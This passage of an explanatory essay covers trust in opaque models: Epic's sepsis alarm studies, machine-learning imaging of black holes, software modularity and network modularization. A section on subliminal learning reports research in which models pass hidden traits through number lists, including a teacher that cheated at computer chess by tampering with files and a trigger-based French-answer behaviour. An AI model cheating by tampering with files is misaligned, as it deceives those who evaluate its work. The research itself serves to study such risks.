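The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of the stays without sepsis (its specificity). Its AUC of 0.63 is easy to misread as the share of sepsis cases it caught. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* says that the model "correctly flags sepsis risk only 63% of the time", nearly twice the actual share.

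Most of the alarm's alerts are false, despite its specificity of 83%, because sepsis is rare. Out of 1,000 patients, 70 (7%) will have sepsis, and the alarm will go off for 33% of them, or about 23. It will also go off for 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or about 158. Only about one in eight of these 181 alerts is true. In a ward where half the patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 165 true alerts and 85 false ones per 1,000 patients. To judge the alarm, a hospital therefore needs to know how common sepsis is among its own patients, as well as the alarm's sensitivity and specificity.

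In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two AUCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. The two groups had measured different things, and a hospital that wants an early warning needs the Michigan measurement.

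Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at the low one. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC either, because the AUC is calculated from the scores without picking a threshold.

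Epic's stronger argument was that the model might have helped 183 patients with sepsis, because it flagged them and they did not get antibiotics promptly. But staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worth it depends on how long a check takes and what else the staff would be doing.

### Scores that follow the doctors

A later Michigan study tested the model using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, and its accuracy was about 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

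Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, which raises the score and sets off the alarm at a quarter past two. If the patient meets the formal criteria at four, the alert counts as a correct prediction nearly two hours ahead, though the doctor learned nothing from it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, says the model learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology". That goes further than Wiens did, and the model may well have used both. But the first version did use antibiotics as an input, so her suspicion seems well founded.

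Researchers elsewhere also had poor results with the first version, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024), who tested it in two county emergency departments. In a meta-analysis of several Epic tools, the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

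Performance can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patient mix may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched.

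### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A single small tree is easy to read, but the sum of many is much harder to follow than a regression. Epic also changed how sepsis is defined for the model's predictions, from billing codes to a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients.

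In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the alarm caught 60% of the cases they counted. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The last column of the table includes those patients as missed cases.

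| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that were true | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all cases caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The last column is a little harsh, since a warning could hardly have come earlier for someone who already had sepsis an hour after arriving. But a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" should know that the figure may not apply to all its patients.

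The first version kept running in the background on the same patients, without alerting anyone. It did worse everywhere, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts would have been correct. Epic replaced a fairly simple formula with a less readable model and got a better alarm. The improvement may not have come from the trees themselves, because the definition of sepsis and the local training changed at the same time.

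The study acknowledges a weakness in its definition of sepsis, which requires that staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Staff may do both because of an alert, and this can help make the alert count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the second version had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another sign that a doctor is worried. Some of the second version's accuracy may therefore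 still come from clinicians' actions, though it keeps much more of its accuracy than the first version did when later scores are excluded.

Most of its alerts are still false. The problem looks worse if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, because the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff in the four health systems would then have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeats for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

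By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first. Epic has a separate model for children, so success with adults is little evidence of how well that model works. In a study of 166,943 emergency visits by children in New York, it found 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct, TechTarget reports.

None of these figures shows whether the alarm saves lives, and the four-system study of Epic's second version did not set out to measure deaths. Johns Hopkins University says its rival system has cut deaths by nearly 20%, and the Food and Drug Administration cleared that system in May, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

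### What American developers have to disclose

After the 2021 study, the researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The federal government later required developers to disclose some information through its certification of health records software. Developers have a strong reason to comply because hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

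The HTI-1 rule required developers to provide a "model card" for predictive tools, disclosing the data sources and other attributes. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls these requirements narrow but among the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

A new government rule, HTI-5, removes all the required disclosures about the sources of predictive tools, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule was published on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), so the old requirements remain in force until then. The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

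The agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, argues that the certification rules take up developers' time and that well-established functions will survive without them. The second claim is plausible for a function that doctors use every day and would miss, but less so for a disclosure that a hospital may never have read. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that developers may still have duties under their contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some tools, the Food and Drug Administration's rules.

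Epic's customers may notice little change if the company keeps telling them how it developed the model, as Dutta and colleagues say it does for the second version. A hospital whose supplier discloses less will have to negotiate for those details, and it would be worth asking for a list of the model's inputs and a definition of the outcome it predicts. With those two facts about the first version, a hospital could have quickly guessed that it needed to check whether alerts came before or after the doctors' orders.

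### Filling in a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a group of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one telescope the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the picture, but there are few pairs, so most components are missing and very different pictures fit the same data.

Suppose a picture is a strip of four pixels, and the telescopes measure only that its total brightness is 8 and that its left half is as bright as its right half. The strip could be (4, 0, 0, 4), with a dark centre, or (0, 4, 4, 0), with a bright one. It could also be an even (2, 2, 2, 2). To choose between them, an imaging algorithm has to add an assumption. If that assumption favours smooth pictures, the algorithm will return the even strip.

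In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) team published the first picture of a black hole's shadow, at the centre of the galaxy M87. The algorithms that produced the picture used general assumptions, such as smoothness and compactness. Because any of these could have distorted the result, the team made pictures by several methods and compared them. They trusted the ring because it appeared across the methods, but not the positions of bright spots on it, which changed with the method.

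This takes years. The picture published in 2019 used data from 2017, and the team published its picture from the 2018 data in 2024. Planned new telescopes would extend observations from about a week a year to three months or more. Doboszewski and Elder, the philosophers from the first section who wrote about black-boxing, ask whether the EHT could use machine learning to keep up, and whether it would need to understand the models it used. When they wrote, the EHT had not used machine learning in its official pictures, but researchers connected with it had published a picture made with a machine-learning method called PRIMO.

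PRIMO replaces the general assumptions with specific ones from physics. It is trained on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot, magnetised gas near a black hole. It extracts principal components from these snapshots, which are basic patterns that reproduce the snapshots when mixed in the right amounts. It then looks for the mixture that best matches the telescopes' measurements, and uses that mixture to fill in everything they did not measure.

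In the four-pixel example, suppose every simulation is a mixture of two patterns, (2, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, −1, −1). A mixture of *x* times the first and *y* times the second has a total brightness of 4*x*, and its left half is brighter than its right by 4*y*. The measurements require 4*x* = 8 and 4*y* = 0, so *x* is 2, *y* is 0, and the picture is (4, 0, 0, 4). PRIMO's picture has a dark centre, although no measurement showed one. The picture is right if real black holes resemble the simulated ones.

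The resulting picture of M87's black hole is about twice as sharp as the original. Like the four-pixel version, PRIMO is fairly easy to understand. It uses no deep neural network, and people do not generally consider the kind of learning it does opaque.

### When to trust an unread component

Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for relying on an algorithm in this work, whether or not anyone understands it. The table lists the conditions and how well PRIMO meets each one.

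| Condition | Requirement | PRIMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied training data | The examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities | Many shapes of image, all from one kind of simulation |
| Bias tracking | People study how their choices could distort results, and keep doing so | Encouraging tests for M87, more worrying for our own galaxy |
| Testing on known ground | People try it first where other methods have already given answers | Met at the telescopes' normal resolution, but not for finer detail |
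| Independent agreement | Other methods that do not share its assumptions reach the same result | Hard to establish |

They illustrate a failure of the first condition with a cosmology experiment. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation. The model was inscrutable, so nobody could easily find out why, but testing was enough to reveal the failure.

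If an algorithm meets the first three conditions, Doboszewski and Elder think the EHT could use it to watch the black holes it has already photographed, at the resolution it has already reached. Astronomers could check any surprising result with the slower methods. To go beyond what anyone has seen, they would also need independent agreement. This is hard to get for PRIMO because its simulations assume a black hole mass that comes partly from the 2019 analysis, which used the same data. Some of any agreement between PRIMO and the older methods would therefore come from what they share. PRIMO's developers also published a second picture, blurred to the telescopes' normal resolution, which Doboszewski and Elder consider the safer guide.

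A project can meet these conditions with little effort, as a search for asteroids in old Hubble photographs shows. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train a neural network on Google's servers. The network found 2,487 further possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The scientists didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could look at each picture and decide for themselves. A false alarm took only a few moments to reject, and missing an asteroid put nobody in danger.

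### The trouble upstream

Doboszewski and Elder found the most worrying opacity in the simulations that PRIMO learns from, which involve no machine learning. The simulations work reasonably well for M87, where a clear group of them reproduces what astronomers observe, but less well for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

The EHT team used eleven tests to compare simulations of Sagittarius A* with observations. None of the standard simulations passed all eleven, but two passed the nine that don't concern how quickly the source flickers. Six experimental simulations passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran them for longer.

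The failed test isn't useful to the astronomers because they can't tell from it what to fix. The simulations may leave out some physics, one of the eleven facts may be wrong, or the computation may have introduced an error. The simulations are so complicated that nobody can trace the failure to a particular assumption. This inscrutability matters to the people who built them, and Doboszewski and Elder say somebody should open this black box.

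An astronomer could therefore read and understand every line of PRIMO and still get a misleading picture of Sagittarius A*. There is some reassurance for M87, because researchers could rebuild images of black holes using patterns learned from random blobs, which contained no black hole physics. They needed more patterns to do it, so in that case the physics seems to have made the method more efficient without determining the image.

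The sepsis model's developers first treated billing codes as a correct record of who had sepsis. The codes were unreliable, but someone who inspected only the model's weights would not have seen that.

### Reliable for what

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma have made a general case for trusting medical models that nobody has read. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing a model's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. As Doboszewski and Elder present it, nobody needs to understand the inside of the model for this trust to be justified, just as people trusted microscopes before they fully understood the optics.

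Whether the sepsis alarm is right "most of the time" depends on which results are counted. In the Michigan study, the first version of Epic's alarm classified 30,618 of 38,455 stays correctly, or 80%. An alarm that never went off would have been right for 93% of them, because only 7% of the stays involved sepsis. Epic's alarm was right 95% of the time when it stayed silent and 12% of the time when it went off. A reliabilist can handle this by specifying which result has to be reliable. For a nurse responding to an alert, the relevant figure is 12%.

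With that correction, reliabilism gives sensible results. It doesn't justify the trust hospitals placed in the first version, which hundreds of them were using by the time the Michigan team did what it called the first independent validation. It supports more trust in the second version, even though its trees are harder to read, provided that each hospital tests it on its own patients and keeps testing it. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

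Reliabilism is less helpful for deciding which tests to run. An alarm that went off whenever a doctor ordered antibiotics could have an excellent record of predicting sepsis and still be useless as a warning. The Michigan researchers found a problem like this without examining the model's internals, but they had to suspect it first. Knowing that antibiotics are an input is an obvious reason to suspect it. Reading a component, or at least its list of inputs, can therefore be worthwhile even for people who would judge it only by its results.

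### The missing link

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what it takes to understand the world through a model, as opposed to trusting its predictions. She argues that link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, limits understanding more than opacity does.

Before turning to deep neural networks, her main case, she considers a simple model whose workings are fully visible. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours would stay put if three matched it and move if only two did. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule required only 30% of a coin's neighbours to match. The model showed that mild individual preferences could segregate a city, but not that they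 had done so in any real one. Evidence about people's actual preferences came only years later, and until then nobody could say whether the model explained a real neighbourhood, even though everybody understood how it worked.

Sullivan adds that people routinely leave parts of a model unread and lose nothing by it. A climate scientist who uses a factorial doesn't need to know which of two quite different methods the program used to compute it. Whether Schelling used coins or a computer also makes no difference to his explanation.

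The first sepsis model supports her. It was a regression, about as readable as a medical model gets. Suppose Epic had published every weight, and the one on antibiotics had been large and positive. Readers might have concluded that antibiotics cause sepsis or, if they were careful, that doctors give antibiotics to people who seem to have it. Either way, they wouldn't have learned much about how sepsis develops. They would need evidence that the model's inputs track the illness and not the response to it to learn that, and the drop in accuracy before a blood culture is evidence that the inputs track the response.

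The link is also uncertain because medicine has no single agreed definition of sepsis. In the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 2,366 cases by the definition that hospitals use for quality reports and 5,832 by Sepsis-3. Even a fully transparent model of sepsis under one definition would therefore be a questionable guide to sepsis under the other.

Sullivan's argument does less to justify a company keeping its model secret. In her factorial example, nobody needs to read the code because mathematicians have already proved that both methods give the same answer. With the sepsis alarm, outsiders needed to know the inputs and the definition of sepsis to work out what evidence was missing. Hiding those details makes the link harder to check, even if publishing them would not have made it stronger.

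## Reusing parts of trained networks

Hospitals that rely on a sepsis alarm without examining how it works are doing what programmers routinely do with ordinary software and consider good practice. The computer scientist David Parnas made the classic argument for this practice in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which discusses how to divide a program into parts.

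His example is a program that builds an index. It takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. From the line "sealed black box" it would print:

- black box sealed
- box sealed black
- sealed black box

Most programmers would divide a program that reads, shifts, sorts and prints lines of text into one part for each step. Parnas objected that every part would then depend on how the lines are stored. Computers of the time often packed four characters into one unit of memory, and anyone who changed the packing would have to rewrite every part. In his alternative, one part stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 7. Only the storage part depends on the packing, so changing the packing doesn't require rewriting the others. The two finished programs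 could be identical when they run, but they differ in what each programmer has to know.

Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides a design decision that is difficult or is likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. He faulted his own design for specifying too much. It fixed the order of the shifted lines, though no other part needed that order, and so ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

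Parnas argues that information hiding also makes a program easier to understand, because people can study one module at a time. In the step-by-step design, understanding the printing part required knowing something about the other three. Being a black box is therefore an advantage if the term means a sealed component.

Software engineers distinguish two ways of reusing a component. In black-box reuse, they use it unchanged, through its interface alone. In white-box reuse, they read the code and change it, which gives them more freedom but means they must maintain their own copy. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, doesn't fit either category well. The engineer gets her own altered copy, but without the understanding of its internals that white-box reuse normally requires.

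### Changing anything changes everything

A learned model can have a very clean interface, but a module in Parnas's sense must also be replaceable without disturbing the rest of the system. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, argues that learned models usually fail this test because changing anything changes everything. A model mixes its inputs together, so nobody can improve one input without affecting how the model uses the others. The paper calls this entanglement.

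The bank's loan score, 2 + 1.5*a* − 4*b* + 0.5*c*, is a simple example. Suppose that for most past borrowers, the years at their address (*c*) were roughly twice their monthly income in thousands (*a*). If the bank stops asking about addresses and retrains, the weight on income will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5, because income now also stands in for years at address.

Entanglement also extends to other people's systems. Suppose the website's developers notice that the score they buy from the bank is one point too low for self-employed people, so they add a point for them. A self-employed applicant who ought to score 4.5 gets 3.5 from the bank and 4.5 from the website, which correctly predicts a refusal because the cut-off is 5. When the bank finds and fixes its error, the same applicant gets 4.5 from the bank and 5.5 from the website, which now wrongly predicts that she will get a loan. Improving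 the bank's model has made the website's predictions worse, even though the interface hasn't changed.

Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such adjustments a correction cascade. They also warn about undeclared consumers, people who use a model's output without telling its owner. If the people running the website are undeclared consumers, the bank can't warn them.

Ordinary programs have this problem too, because programmers sometimes come to depend on a bug. But an ordinary module can have a specification that settles who is at fault. For example, a programmer can check whether Parnas's storage module returns the third character of the second word when asked for it. A loan score is an estimate, so some error is expected. The bank could promise a certain average accuracy, but it would have kept that promise both before and after the fix. The website had relied on the pattern of the errors,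 which interface descriptions don't normally cover.

### Cutting a network into modules

Some researchers have tried to get closer to Parnas's ideal by dividing networks into separately reusable parts. In 2020, Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan proposed a method for networks that sort inputs into classes. For each class, they removed connections from the trained network until what was left could answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a 7. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki, in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021), objected that the method did not work for more complex models and called the whole field preliminary. Pan and Rajan later turned to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). These networks pass small filters over a picture to pick out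 local patterns.

*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that modules from one of Pan and Rajan's methods still kept 76% of the original weights. Large modules are hard to avoid if nothing in the training encourages the network to use different weights for different classes, so Qi and colleagues changed the training. They borrowed two terms from software engineering, cohesion (related things belong in one module) and coupling (modules should depend on each other as little as possible), and measured both by the overlap between the filters that different pictures use. If one picture of a cat uses filters 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four filters, an overlap of 0.5. The training rewards overlap between pictures of the same class and penalises it between classes. The resulting modules kept about 15% of the filters, and accuracy fell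 by 1.13 percentage points.

Their method, MwT, attaches a small extra network to each layer to pick out the relevant filters. MODA, a later method from Ngo, Hassan and colleagues' *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), adds three penalties to the usual training error instead of using extra networks. One applies when pictures of the same class activate different neurons, another when pictures of different classes activate the same neurons, and the third to total activity. After training, a neuron joins the module for a class if it is active for at least 90% of that class's training pictures. A neuron that is active for 95% of cat pictures and 40% of dog pictures goes into the cat module only. If it is active for 95% of both, each module gets a copy.

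To test reuse, the researchers assembled modules into smaller classifiers, such as one that only tells cats from birds, and measured their accuracy without further training. They tried all 1,013 combinations of two or more classes for the ten-class networks and a sample of combinations for the hundred-class ones. The table gives average results for VGG16, an older image network. GradSplitter and INCITE are methods that cut up a network after ordinary training.

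| Method | Accuracy, 10-class data | Accuracy, 100-class data | Share of weights in a module, 10-class data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network, ordinary training | 95.2% | 78.2% | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% |
| MwT, without retraining | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% |

The comparison is a reasonable test, because a part that needs retraining whenever somebody combines it with others is not very modular. It does put MwT at a disadvantage, since MwT's designers intended people to retrain the assembled classifier.

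Replacement is a stricter test, because the new part comes from a different network. Ngo and colleagues deliberately trained weak classifiers, using either a tenth of the data or a twentieth of the usual training time. They then replaced each classifier's output for one class with the output of a module from a stronger network. On average, accuracy on the replaced class rose by about 12 points. In one case, accuracy on cars rose by 17 points and accuracy on the other classes rose by 0.4.

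To use the module, the researchers had to train an extra layer on the weak network's own data to put the two networks' confidence scores on the same scale. Otherwise, a score of 8 from one network might indicate less confidence than a 5 from the other. MODA improved the replaced class in 38 of 40 cases, while an earlier method that swapped outputs without this step did so in only 16. This is another example of entanglement, since the weak network's other outputs were tuned to the old part. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training, particularly for networks that had barely been trained.

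Module size also depends heavily on the network. On 100 classes of larger photographs, MODA's modules for VGG16 kept 8% to 9% of the weights, but those for another common network, ResNet18, kept 98% to 99%. One of these sets of photographs contained only breeds of dog, and a ResNet18 module for a single breed was on average 99.1% of the network. VGG16's modules are probably smaller because most of its weights are in layers near the end, where the classes are easiest to separate.

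All of these networks classify images, and the largest has about 135 million weights, less than 1/200 as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. Ngo and colleagues leave language models and other transformers to future work. A language model also has no short list of classes that could be used to divide it into parts.

### A separate part is not a readable part

Ngo and colleagues suggest that separating a network's functions could make it easier to explain. Separation does show people where to look, but the cat module from the ten-class VGG16 is still inscrutable. It has about 900,000 weights, roughly four times as many as the addition network that several teams took years to explain. Someone who has the module knows that it recognises cats and can delete or move it, but doesn't know whether it responds to ears, fur or the sofas that cats tend to sit on.

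Parnas's modules were easier to understand because each one hid a decision that a person had made and could name. Dividing a network by class doesn't isolate decisions in this way. In the ten-class VGG16, modules overlap by more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers, which detect edges and textures, and by less than 0.15% in the last three. Changing how the network handles edges would therefore mean changing every module, just as a change in packing affected every part of the step-by-step index program.

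### A preference carried by numbers

The website in the loan example relied on something it could have measured, but a component can also have traits that neither its interface nor its training data would lead anyone to look for. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

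The OpenAI service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments is no longer available. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. It goes as follows:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves, say, owls and thinks about them all the time.
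2. Ask it to continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the new model for its favourite animal.

A control student gets the same training, but on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt. Students trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour owls, or something else, tend to name that favourite more often than the control does.

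The effect can be very large. When the teacher's prompt concerned Donald Trump instead of an animal, the student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers prompted to prefer them, and Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect with any trait. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though usually more weakly than training on numbers.

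Reading the numbers would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers contained faint hints, such as extra nines from a cat-lover because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a signal that depended on such learned associations, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that the signal lies mostly in accidental connections that teacher and student share, though it doesn't exclude all hints.

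Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction, and in that model the direction also happens to favour the word "owl". When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it generated numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

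In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred behaviors other than harmless preferences for animals. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by tampering with the files. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In most of these experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative numbers as well as from the numbers themselves. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much such transfer matters for commercial models, whose training data is larger and more varied.

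### Whether the models must share a base

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference transferred only if teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same thing with a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. It raised the accuracy of Qwen students from 27% to as much as 60%, but a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. Blank and colleagues' mechanism would explain this, because a direction that favours owls in one model has no particular meaning in another.

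The condition now looks less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students using small research models that differ in known ways. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
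| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs but is much weaker, at least through numbers. It was stronger when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This can happen because a student can learn from the probability of "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from one small Pythia model to a larger one.

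Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized corrections and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million. Both results could be right for the models tested.

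Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. One of their student models named the wolf 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% without one. This fragility makes the effect less likely to matter by accident, but it also makes components harder to test, because a tester who leaves out the system prompt could miss a trait that appears as soon as customers use the product.

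### From one component into another

A student's trait can also affect a larger system that uses the student as a component. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-Image, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. A language model inside it turns the description into numbers for the part that draws. They trained copies of this model on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, then put the copies in place of the original and changed nothing else.

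The interface was identical, but installing the student of the cat-loving teacher raised the share of pictures showing a cat by 8.9 percentage points for the description "My favorite cute creature". Preferences for colours and artistic styles did not show up in the pictures, although the researchers could detect them inside the language model. Students of a teacher that hated cats also led to more pictures of cats, so the trait was cruder than the word "preference" suggests.

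Few companies would worry about a nine-point rise in cat pictures. But the customer could have read an accurate description of the interface and every line of the fine-tuning data without finding any mention of cats.

### What a deployer can say about a borrowed model

Suppose a company makes an app that illustrates children's stories, and its picture generator includes a language model that another firm has fine-tuned. Even if someone checked the fine-tuning data and found no violent text, the company can't conclude that the model has no tendency towards violence, because a teacher model with that tendency may have generated the data.

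The company can also report its tests if it states which version and system prompt it used. Comparing pictures from the fine-tuned model with pictures from the original is a good test, because any difference must come from the fine-tuning or from chance. But the company would find the extra cats only if it thought to count animals. A behaviour with a trigger, like the French answers, would be even harder to find.

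With the weights of both versions, the company could also use the weight lens, a tool from Amjith and colleagues that lists the words the change in the weights tends to promote. The tool doesn't need the training data, and it identified the trait of nearly every student, including colours that never appeared in the pictures. A clean result would support a claim such as "we examined the changes to the weights and found no sign of an added preference". The company shouldn't claim more than that, because Amjith and colleagues tested for traits that a single word can name, and a rule about when to answer in French may not leave as clear a trace.

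A company that removes a module from a network should be careful about saying that the network has lost the matching ability. Deleting the module for one class stops the network from giving that answer, but the layers it shared with other modules remain.

The company can also ask its supplier which base model the component started from and which other models produced its training data. The risk is greatest when one of those other models has the same base as the component. A different base lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If the supplier won't answer, the company can still describe how the component behaved in its tests, but it has to say that it doesn't know which models the component learned from.

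## A refused phone contract: what a court says must be explained

A company can also buy a credit score as a sealed component, and the customers it turns away will want to know why. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment had found her credit too poor. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which sells such scores.

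CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People can ask for this information when a computer alone has made a decision that significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet replied that any further information was a trade secret. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, its judgment of 27 February 2025, sets out what such a company must explain.

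Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused CK anything, and the phone company may have known only the result, so each could have said that the other owed CK the explanation. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier ruling prevents this. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The company that supplies the score as a component therefore has to explain it.

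### An explanation that did not fit the facts

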